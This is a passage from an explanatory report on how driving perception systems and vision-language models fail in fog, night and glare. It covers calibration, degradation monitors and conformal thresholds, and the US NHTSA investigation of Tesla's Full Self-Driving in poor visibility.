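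Some of the gap again comes from what the scenes contain, since Shapiro and colleagues found that ACDC's night images have more of the difficult object categories than its foggy ones. LiDSeg's night scores also varied widely, from about 55 on the validation images to 65 on the test images. Night scores are consistently the lowest, but how far they fall below the others is uncertain.

### Detectors trained only in clear weather

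In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. Compared with their scores on clear BDD100K images, the detectors lost 0 to 3% of their mAP in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

The averages look very different when split by type of object. These are the results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five:

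| | Clear | Fog | Night | Number in fog images | Number in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 2,134 | 2,000 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 238 | 829 |
| Buses | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 23 | 57 |
| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 401 | 22 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.32 | | |

The average gives each category equal weight, so 23 buses count as much as 2,134 cars. In fog, better scores for buses and trucks hid a 10% drop in the score for people, and all five detectors' scores for people dropped by 9 to 13%. At night, the very low scores for buses and trucks are based on 79 vehicles. Counting only cars and people, YOLO11m's loss at night is 27% instead of 54%, which is still serious.

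Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the weather, but the detectors also moved from BDD100K to ACDC, which has different cameras, streets and vehicles. The study has no scores for clear ACDC images, so the two effects can't be separated. If ACDC's foggy scenes are easier than BDD100K's clear ones, as the object sizes suggest, the near-zero loss in fog could understate the harm from fog. The change of dataset also affects the results for the other conditions, in an unknown direction.

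Shapiro and colleagues used only the ACDC dataset. They trained each detector on clear images plus images from one other condition, then tested it on all the conditions. Adding night images gave the best result at night. In fog, however, the detector trained with fog images scored 44.6, while those trained with rain or snow images scored about 51, possibly because the rain and snow images showed more varied traffic. Adding images of a condition is therefore not always the best way to improve detection in that condition.

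### Fog and sunlight in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can change one weather setting without changing the street. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. They set cloud, rain, fog density, sun height and sun direction to three levels each, and combined these with four arrangements of objects that hid the sign to different degrees, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios.

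The test required five detectors to detect the sign with an average confidence of at least 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of it, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Fog density and the sun's height had the largest effects among the weather settings, and the worst combination was thick fog with the sun below the horizon.

This ranking is less reliable than it sounds, because the team based it on how much the predicted probabilities varied between detectors, and that variation also disappears when every detector misses the sign. In one of the later scenarios, with an altered sign in clear weather, average confidence fell to about 0.15 while the variation between detectors shrank. The ranking also depends on the range of each setting. The sun moved from 57° above the horizon to 10° below it, from day to night, while fog and rain each went up to 67% of the simulator's scale. The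 direction of the fog effect is better supported, because YOLOv8's average confidence fell as fog thickened in all four arrangements.

The most dramatic examples are due more to obstruction than to weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 m, which was already too late. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced that distance to 11 to 12 m.

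The study's formula for stopping distance adds another way in which weather matters. For speed $s$ in km/h, reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$, the distance in metres is

$$\frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 51 m on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). Bad weather can double the distance at which a detector must find a sign and also make distant signs harder to find. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario, which made their test too lenient in heavy rain.

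### What each kind of test can show

Artificial fog isolates the effect of fog but doesn't fully reproduce fog on a road. A simulator can also vary the sun, the road and the traffic, and stage dangerous situations safely, but a detector's scores there may reflect how it responds to computer graphics.

Photographs taken in real weather capture all of its effects on a camera, so they are the best evidence that a model works in the conditions they cover. They are poor evidence of how much of the model's error the weather caused, because the scenes change along with the weather. A fog chamber such as Cerema's combines real fog with a fixed scene, but that scene is limited to one short street and a few staged objects.

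### Does accuracy in clear weather predict accuracy in fog?

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that across many image benchmarks, a model's accuracy on familiar images closely tracked its accuracy on shifted ones. If this held for fog, engineers could choose between detectors using clear-weather scores alone.

Models that score higher on clear images also tend to score higher on degraded ones, at least when the models differ a lot. Across the 16 image models for which Li and colleagues list both scores, the rank correlation between accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and accuracy on LAION-C is about 0.96. The more accurate models had mostly trained on more data, which could explain why they did well on both. For Leta and colleagues' nine standard networks, the rank correlation between clear-weather and dense-fog scores is about 0.79. Mahin and colleagues' five detectors rank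 the same in clear weather as they do on average over ACDC's four conditions, except that two detectors are swapped, but five detectors are too few to establish a rule.

The prediction is much less useful for models with similar clear-weather scores. Three of the 16 image models scored between 85.4% and 85.6% on clean photographs but 36%, 42% and 47% on LAION-C. Two of the nine networks, DDRNet and SeaFormer-B, scored 77.8 and 77.7 on clear streets but 56.1 and 64.6 in artificial fog.

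A model's success on one kind of distortion also doesn't fully predict its success on another. Li and colleagues compared how 40 models ranked on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about one pair of models in six ranked in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. They conclude that the only reliable way to measure a model's performance on unfamiliar images is to test it.

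The link between accuracy on clean images and accuracy in poor conditions is weakest when training targets a particular distortion. For instance, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network was almost as accurate as a normally trained one on clean images but much worse in fog. Leta and colleagues' version of DDRNet, which they trained on artificial fog, scored 0.9 points lower than the original on clear streets and 18 points higher in dense fog.

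## Can a classifier tell that it cannot see?

A classifier that fails in fog does less harm if something warns the car, which can then slow down or return control to the driver. Degradation detection is the ability to recognise unreliable sensing, and it is also at issue in the US investigation of Tesla. The simplest warning sign is the classifier's own confidence.

### From scores to confidence

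The last layer of a classifier gives each category $k$ a score $z_k$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scores are 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "empty road". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "pedestrian" is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. Only the differences between scores matter, so 104, 101 and 100 would give the same result. The confidences always add up to 100%, so softmax has no output for an image that fits none of the categories or shows nothing at all.

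Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier's confidence can be high where it has learned nothing. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between its layers. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by larger and larger constants eventually moves it into a region where it stays, and the differences between scores then grow steadily. Doubling scores of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from about 94% to 99.7%, and further growth brings it arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input.

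Hein and colleagues' proof doesn't apply directly to photographs, because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit, and pixel values have a maximum. But they also measured confidence on images with normal pixel values. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise, although none of the ten categories fit either.

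When the team also trained the network to have low confidence on noise, its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible value with ten categories, and to 26% on house numbers, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday objects. A foggy street looks much more like a clear street than like noise, so the same training would probably do little for fog. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra category whose share of the confidence grows far from the training data. This solves the problem in the theorem, which concerns pixel values that go towards infinity, but fog pulls them all towards the brightness of the airlight.

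Poor visibility often lowers an object detector's confidence. Many detectors, including YOLOv8, convert each category's score separately into a number between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax, so all the numbers can be close to zero. When they are, the detector gives the same output for a pedestrian hidden by fog as for an empty road.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups $B_s$ with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

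$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

The expected calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers in clear air. It has 95% confidence in 80 of them, of which 76 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 20, of which 12 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, so the error is zero. Suppose that in fog it has 95% confidence in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 25 are right. The gaps are now 25 and 10 percentage points, and the calibration error is 17.5 points.

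A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. At the invented crossing, where a pedestrian is present one time in five, a classifier that always answers "no pedestrian" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. When fog is so dense that the classifier can't do better than this, the 80% confidence is the only sign that something is wrong.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration on degraded images. It tested several ways of computing confidence on images with 16 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's distortions, each at five strengths. One method, temperature scaling, divides all scores by a constant chosen on undistorted images. (A constant of 2 would reduce the 94% in the example to 74%.) Another, an ensemble, averages the outputs of several separately trained networks (ten in this study).

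| Calibration error in percentage points | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The quartiles are taken over all the distorted versions of the test set, so a quarter of the versions had errors above the upper quartile. Calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions but much less well on strong ones, because a constant that suits clear images may not suit foggy ones. Ensembles did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the advantage came from combining networks and not from size alone.

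Checking an ensemble for disagreement does not reveal a mistake that all its members make, as when the five detectors tested by Vassilev and colleagues all missed the stop sign.

Recent results for driving come mostly from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such models with up to 10 billion parameters, two of them built for driving. They added artificial fog, glare, motion blur and blurred patches like dirt on a lens. These are the results on 1,117 questions about street scenes, such as how many cars are visible:

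| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fog | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, fog | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 41% | 30% | 50 | 52 | 63 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38% | 35% | 30% | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% | 42% | 37% | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35% | 38% | 36% | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50% | 47% | 45% | 19 | 20 | 22 |

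Calibration was already poor on the original images, and fog made it only slightly worse. Glare made it much worse for three of the models. The fog was a cloudy overlay that ignored distance, so it may have hidden less than real fog would. The models were also small, chosen because a car needs quick answers, and the largest current models may do better.

Calibration describes an average over many answers, but safe driving also requires identifying which answers to distrust. Mammen and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. On questions from French driving theory tests, all five models scored between 49% and 57%, with or without distortions, where 50% is chance. Calibration can also improve while AUROC worsens. On the street-scene questions, fog reduced DriveFusionQA's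 calibration error but lowered its AUROC from 62% to 60%.

### Three different things to detect

The warning a car needs depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | A sofa on the road in clear air | Treat it as an obstacle of unknown type |
| Unfamiliar condition | A nearby car in light fog, seen by a model trained on clear days | Rely on the model only if tests show that it copes |
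| Input too poor to decide from | A patch of road that fog has turned plain grey | Slow down or use another sensor |

Many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs are meant to catch objects from categories the classifier never learned, and researchers often test them on images of such objects, as Hein and colleagues did. A method that responds to strong visual features matching no known category will not detect dense fog, because fog weakens features and adds few new ones. Its designers may even have trained it to ignore weather.

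A monitor that measures how far an image is from the training images may reject foggy images that the classifier handles well. FogDrive's fog-trained detector scored as well in light simulated fog as the clear-trained one did in clear air. A monitor trained only on clear images could still flag every one of those foggy frames.

The opposite mistake occurs when the training set includes dense fog. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions then gives no alarm, because the fog is familiar, even when the image no longer shows whether anyone is on the road. Whether an image is clear enough also depends on distance. In the same frame, a car 10 m away may be obvious and a pedestrian 60 m away invisible, so a single warning for the whole image is too crude.

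Ovadia and colleagues also found that a method can be good at detecting unfamiliar objects but less reliable on distorted images of familiar ones. When they showed the CIFAR-10 networks house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most uncertain answers of all the methods, as a detector of unfamiliar objects should. On strongly distorted images of familiar objects, its calibration was worse than the ensemble's.

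### Rare fog and false alarms

Even a good fog monitor produces mostly false alarms if fog is rare. Take a million minutes of driving with dense fog in 0.01% of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the fog and gives a false alarm in 2% of clear minutes will produce:

| | Minutes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 100 | 90 |
| No dense fog | 999,900 | 19,998 |

Only one alert in 223 is true. A driver would soon learn to ignore the alerts, and a car that braked at each one would be dangerous. Designers therefore raise the monitor's threshold.

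Lowering the false-alarm rate makes the monitor miss more fog, and how much more depends on how much its readings in fog and clear air overlap. If both sets of readings are normally distributed with the same spread, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.01% reduces the share of foggy minutes it detects from 90% to about 35%. The monitor now gives 35 true alerts and 100 false ones, so roughly one alert in four is true, but the car gets no warning in 65 of the 100 foggy minutes.

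Waiting for three positive minutes in a row before alerting reduces false alarms. If errors in different minutes were independent, it would cut them to about 8 and still catch roughly 73% of the fog. But errors tend to persist, because a smear on the lens or a pale overcast sky can cause wrong readings for an hour. The alert also comes two minutes late, and a car at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km in that time.

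Information about local weather also helps. If 1% of minutes are foggy on autumn mornings in a valley, the original monitor would give 9,000 true alerts and 19,800 false ones per million of those minutes, so nearly a third of its alerts would be true. A forecast of fog can therefore justify a lower threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The same trade-off applies to the detector itself. Vassilev and colleagues set a high confidence threshold of 0.75 for stop signs, partly because false detections can make a car brake for nothing. They also required the confidence to stay above that level as the car approached, since a sudden drop could make the car stop braking. In fog, a threshold this high makes the detector miss more real stop signs.

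Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, started from the share of objects a detector may miss and worked back to the threshold. They used conformal risk control, a statistical method that needs labelled images from the conditions of use but no retraining. Let $\hat{R}(\tau)$ be the average share of objects missed per image, over $n$ such images, when the detector discards everything with a confidence below $\tau$. To keep misses within a limit $\alpha$, the method chooses the highest threshold for which

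$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the small sample by adding one more image in which the detector misses everything. With a limit of 20%, the measured miss rate must be at most 19.4% for 128 images and at most 12% for 10 images.

If a new image comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the expected share of its objects that the detector misses is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. This is an average over images, so the detector may miss a share far above $\alpha$ in a particular image, or a larger share of pedestrians than of trucks.

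Taylor and colleagues tested this on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They set the thresholds for YOLOv8x on half of the images and checked them on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. With one threshold for all weather, YOLOv8x missed 25% of the objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of the splits. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed about 19% in all four, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

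Night driving was much harder. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear-day images missed 28 to 36% of the objects at night. Thresholds set on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit, as guaranteed, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the list of detected objects nearly useless to a car.

The method also can't find objects that the detector never proposes. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.001, YOLOv8x missed 11 to 18% of the objects, so no threshold could guarantee a lower miss rate. Some of those objects may have been invisible in the image, and others visible but unlike the detector's training images.

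The right threshold depends on the weather, so the car needs a way to identify the conditions. The team's attempts to do this from the camera image did not reliably separate fog from other conditions. If fog is classified as clear weather, the threshold will be too high and the guarantee will no longer apply. The shared threshold's 25% miss rate is a rough indication of the harm, although a threshold set only on clear images could miss more. Using the lower fog threshold in clear air should mainly add false alarms. Fog also varies in density, and the guarantee for a threshold set on moderate fog does not extend to denser fog.

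Taylor and colleagues have since proposed a rule that needs no weather label. The user chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability $p$ of containing a real object, keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The detector should therefore keep the box when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 10$, that means keeping every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. A second model estimates $p$ from the detector's outputs, such as the box's size, its position and the scores for other categories. The team trained it on about 22,000 BDD100K images, and its calibration error on other BDD100K images was only 0.11 points.

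The probabilities were wrong again in DAWN's fog images, where 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% contained real objects. Because the estimates were too low, the rule would discard boxes worth keeping. The rule also sets no limit on misses yet. The team plans to add one, but that version would again need labelled images from each condition.

### Plausible answers without an image

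Vision-language models could in principle answer that an image is too poor to interpret. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving scenes. The researchers gave 12 models the original images, versions with 15 kinds of degradation (including fog and darkness), and completely black images.

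People's scores on the multiple-choice questions fell by about a fifth when the images were degraded, while those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell by less than 3%. The results for black images suggest that GPT-4o's smaller drop was not a sign of robustness. On questions about how an object was moving, which had three possible answers, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the original images and 59.5% with black ones. People scored 93.3% with the original images.

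Xie and colleagues list this comparison for seven models. Without an image, four models' scores changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, but the other three lost 20 to 37 points. The larger version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, so it must have been using the image.

The questions helped the models guess by naming the camera and giving the object's position in the frame, which hints at how the object is moving. In the original driving dataset, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next move. DriveBench has a more even mix of answers, but one model, LLaVA-1.5, still answered "going ahead" under every kind of degradation.

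The models could often recognise the degradation when asked, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. On multiple-choice questions about which weather effect was present, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 70% and GPT-4o scored 57%. When the question referred to the degradation, GPT-4o's accuracy in fog fell by 9 points, and some models replied that they could not determine the answer. The drop in accuracy may be an improvement, because a refusal counts as an error even when the image is too degraded to support an answer. But it is weak evidence that the models were responding to the image, since a question that mentions fog might also make a model less likely to answer when the image is clear.

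Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They took 24 clear street scenes and made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of each. Adding fog changed 32.5% of the answers on average, ranging from 17% for Moondream to 40% for PaliGemma. Gangisetty and colleagues consider this too low, but the right answer to some questions doesn't depend on the weather, so the figure alone doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

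In their tests, all six models scored higher at night than in clear daylight, even though night was the hardest condition for the detectors in earlier tests. Moondream was right 80% of the time at night and 37% in clear daylight. It tended to answer "yes" whatever the image showed, and "yes" is usually right at night when the question is about headlights or slowing down. When the team removed the images, models often still gave confident driving advice.

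A model can be trained to decline to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) pairs each of its 20,151 questions with two sets of images, one with enough evidence to answer and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. A model passes only if it answers correctly in the first case and abstains in the second.

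Without special training, Gemma-4-12B did best of the five models, passing 44% of the test questions, while the others passed 9 to 17%. When evidence was missing, the models still gave an answer 30 to 71% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the motion questions correctly when it had enough frames, but it passed only 1% of them because it almost never abstained when frames were missing.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained two of the models on about 13,000 of these pairs. Gemma's pass rate rose to 81% and Qwen's to 83%, and they answered without enough evidence in less than 2% of cases. Both also gave more correct answers than before when the evidence was sufficient, so training had not made them too cautious. However, none of the images were degraded. The insufficient sets leave out whole frames or camera views, whereas fog leaves every frame in place and gradually removes detail, so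 a model would have to judge how much detail is enough.

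## What has happened in deployed systems?

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, recognises when the car's cameras have become unreliable. The investigation began after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust (Krisher, 2024, *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*). In one, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

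An earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, had ended with a recall meant to keep drivers attentive. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a nonprofit, said that NHTSA was now questioning the car's ability to detect hazards, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

### Nine crashes

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It then upgraded its Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage after the preliminary one. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*).

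NHTSA summarised the first stage in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers to its questions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes this describes.

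An alert just before impact is usually too late. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who reacts in one second needs 81 m to stop and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs 123 m, according to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. The slower driver therefore needs the alert at least 4.4 seconds before reaching a stationary car. If visibility is 50 m, the camera may not show the car by then, so the fog itself has to trigger the alert.

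NHTSA's published documents don't show why FSD missed the vehicles. If a vehicle was still distinguishable in the camera's images, better training might have helped. If glare had saturated that part of the image, no training could have recovered it, and the car would have needed an early warning or another sensor. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for video of each crash, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

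### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded, and sent this software to new and existing cars as an update. The investigation is about this software.

Fog barely weakens a radar's signal and sunlight doesn't interfere with it, so radar could have provided separate evidence of a vehicle ahead. The switch away from radar is therefore a plausible contributor to the crashes, but NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of them.

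Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weak claim, because an earlier alert prevents a crash only if the driver reacts in time, and Tesla did not claim even a possible effect on the other six.

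In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The document that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the agency's concern to the updated monitor and lists six more recent incidents for NHTSA to analyse.

The switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone also coincided with complaints about the opposite error, cars slowing suddenly on an open road. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating this in 2021 and 2022 Tesla models with Autopilot, FSD or cruise control on. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch.

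Tesla released two updates in early 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed that investigation in June 2026 without requiring any action. NHTSA has not connected the braking complaints with the crashes in poor visibility. They could be related, because a higher detection threshold would reduce braking for shadows but cause the system to miss more real obstacles in fog. NHTSA has been trying to find out, among other things, whether Tesla made such a change and how many more obstacles the system missed as a result.

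### What NHTSA wants to know

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many concern the same quantities that researchers measure in the laboratory, but the requests don't show what the answers are.

| NHTSA asked Tesla for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test the monitor | Whether the monitor had enough examples to learn from |
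| The monitor's correct alerts, false alerts and misses, with its threshold | How Tesla balanced misses against false alarms |
| The time from when an obscuring condition comes into view until the monitor recognises it and alerts the driver | Whether the driver has time to react |
| The greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much range FSD loses in each condition |
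| Changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any trade-offs | Whether fewer false alarms came with more misses |
| The reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 | Whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers |

Because fog is rare on the road, a larger share of the alerts will be false there than in a test set with plenty of fog, so the error counts will need careful interpretation.

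The 2024 change that NHTSA asked about turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, a driver has to be looking at the screen to notice the alert. Frequent false alarms could have been a sensible reason for removing the chime, and NHTSA has asked for any tests of how the change affected safety.

NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document it refers to as "Radar Saves Us", and wants the test records and internal messages behind it. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone can do. The title isn't evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded, though it suggests an argument for radar.

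In the letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteouts. These claims matter to the investigation because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over in fog. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

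NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot overcome, such as fog or a bright light source. It notes that wipers and headlights may be enough to overcome ordinary rain and darkness. This definition could exclude some serious failures, since the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested did far worse at night than in fog.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. On this view, a late alert does not relieve the driver of responsibility, since the driver can see the fog too. But a driver who sees the fog, and has watched FSD handle light fog many times, may have no way of telling that it no longer detects the car ahead.

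The company also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could help a great deal where the processing had discarded differences between bright surfaces, but it could not recover detail from saturated pixels or restore light that fog had scattered.

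Tesla presented the technique to NHTSA in July 2025, along with data from low-visibility situations. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential because competitors could benefit from it. Outside researchers therefore can't check the claim against those data.

Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", false braking and the details of each crash. Tesla still had to answer the questions about training data and the chime by the August deadline. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way, and there was no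 public sign by then of a recall over poor visibility.

### An eye test that refused poor images

Unlike FSD, which kept operating on poor images, a medical system in Thailand rejected them. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied its use in 11 clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system checked the images for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Patients could get a result during their visit instead of waiting weeks for a distant specialist to read the photograph.

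To avoid wrong results, the system did not grade photographs below a set quality standard. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, often because of poor lighting. Pupils widen in the dark, which lets the camera record more of the retina, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see an eye specialist, often at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses found this frustrating, particularly when they thought they could read the rejected photograph themselves. The team later changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records.

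Whether the standard was too strict depends on how often the system would have misgraded the images it rejected, which the rejection rate doesn't measure. If the system would have graded nearly all of them correctly, most of the extra journeys were unnecessary. But a referral was safer than a false all-clear if the disease could have been in the part of the retina missing from the image.

A clinic also has more options than a moving car. The nurse can dim the lights and take another photograph, which may be clearer, and a specialist can look at the image the next day. When FSD rejects its camera input at 100 km/h, the driver has to take control within seconds or the car has to slow down safely by itself. Rejecting poor input therefore works only if a good alternative is ready, and FSD's alternative is a driver who may not have been watching closely.

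### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Individual investigations can show how a system failed, but not whether it fails more often than people do. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding tried to compare automated systems with human drivers in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They used records of 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances, then looked for features that were more common in one group.

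In most situations, the results favoured the vehicles with automated driving. However, the odds ratio was 5.25 against them at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 against them for turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows and changing light may confuse the sensors. This explanation is reasonable because low sun causes glare, but the crash records can't confirm it.

The odds ratio is easy to misread as a crash rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 automated-vehicle crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 45 of 1,000 human-driven ones. The odds ratio is

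$$\frac{20/80}{45/955} \approx 5.3$$

If the automated vehicles also drove 20% of their miles at dawn and dusk, and people drove 4.5% of theirs, then neither group had more crashes per mile at dawn and dusk than at other times. The ratio of 5.3 would come entirely from when each group drove. Matching crashes by place or weather does not remove this problem, because a crash database does not record trips that ended safely.

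Differences in reporting add to the uncertainty, because companies testing automated vehicles have to report even minor collisions, whereas many minor collisions between human drivers never reach the police. The dawn-and-dusk result is also poor evidence about FSD. It concerns automated driving systems, most of which use lidar and radar as well as cameras, whereas FSD is a driver-assistance system without lidar or radar.

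Later work has made more use of mileage. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that the taxis had substantially fewer injury crashes per mile. Crashes per mile are a better basis for comparing overall safety, but the study divided crashes by type, such as collisions at junctions, and not by lighting, so it cannot confirm or refute the result for dawn and dusk.

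### What crash counts cannot show

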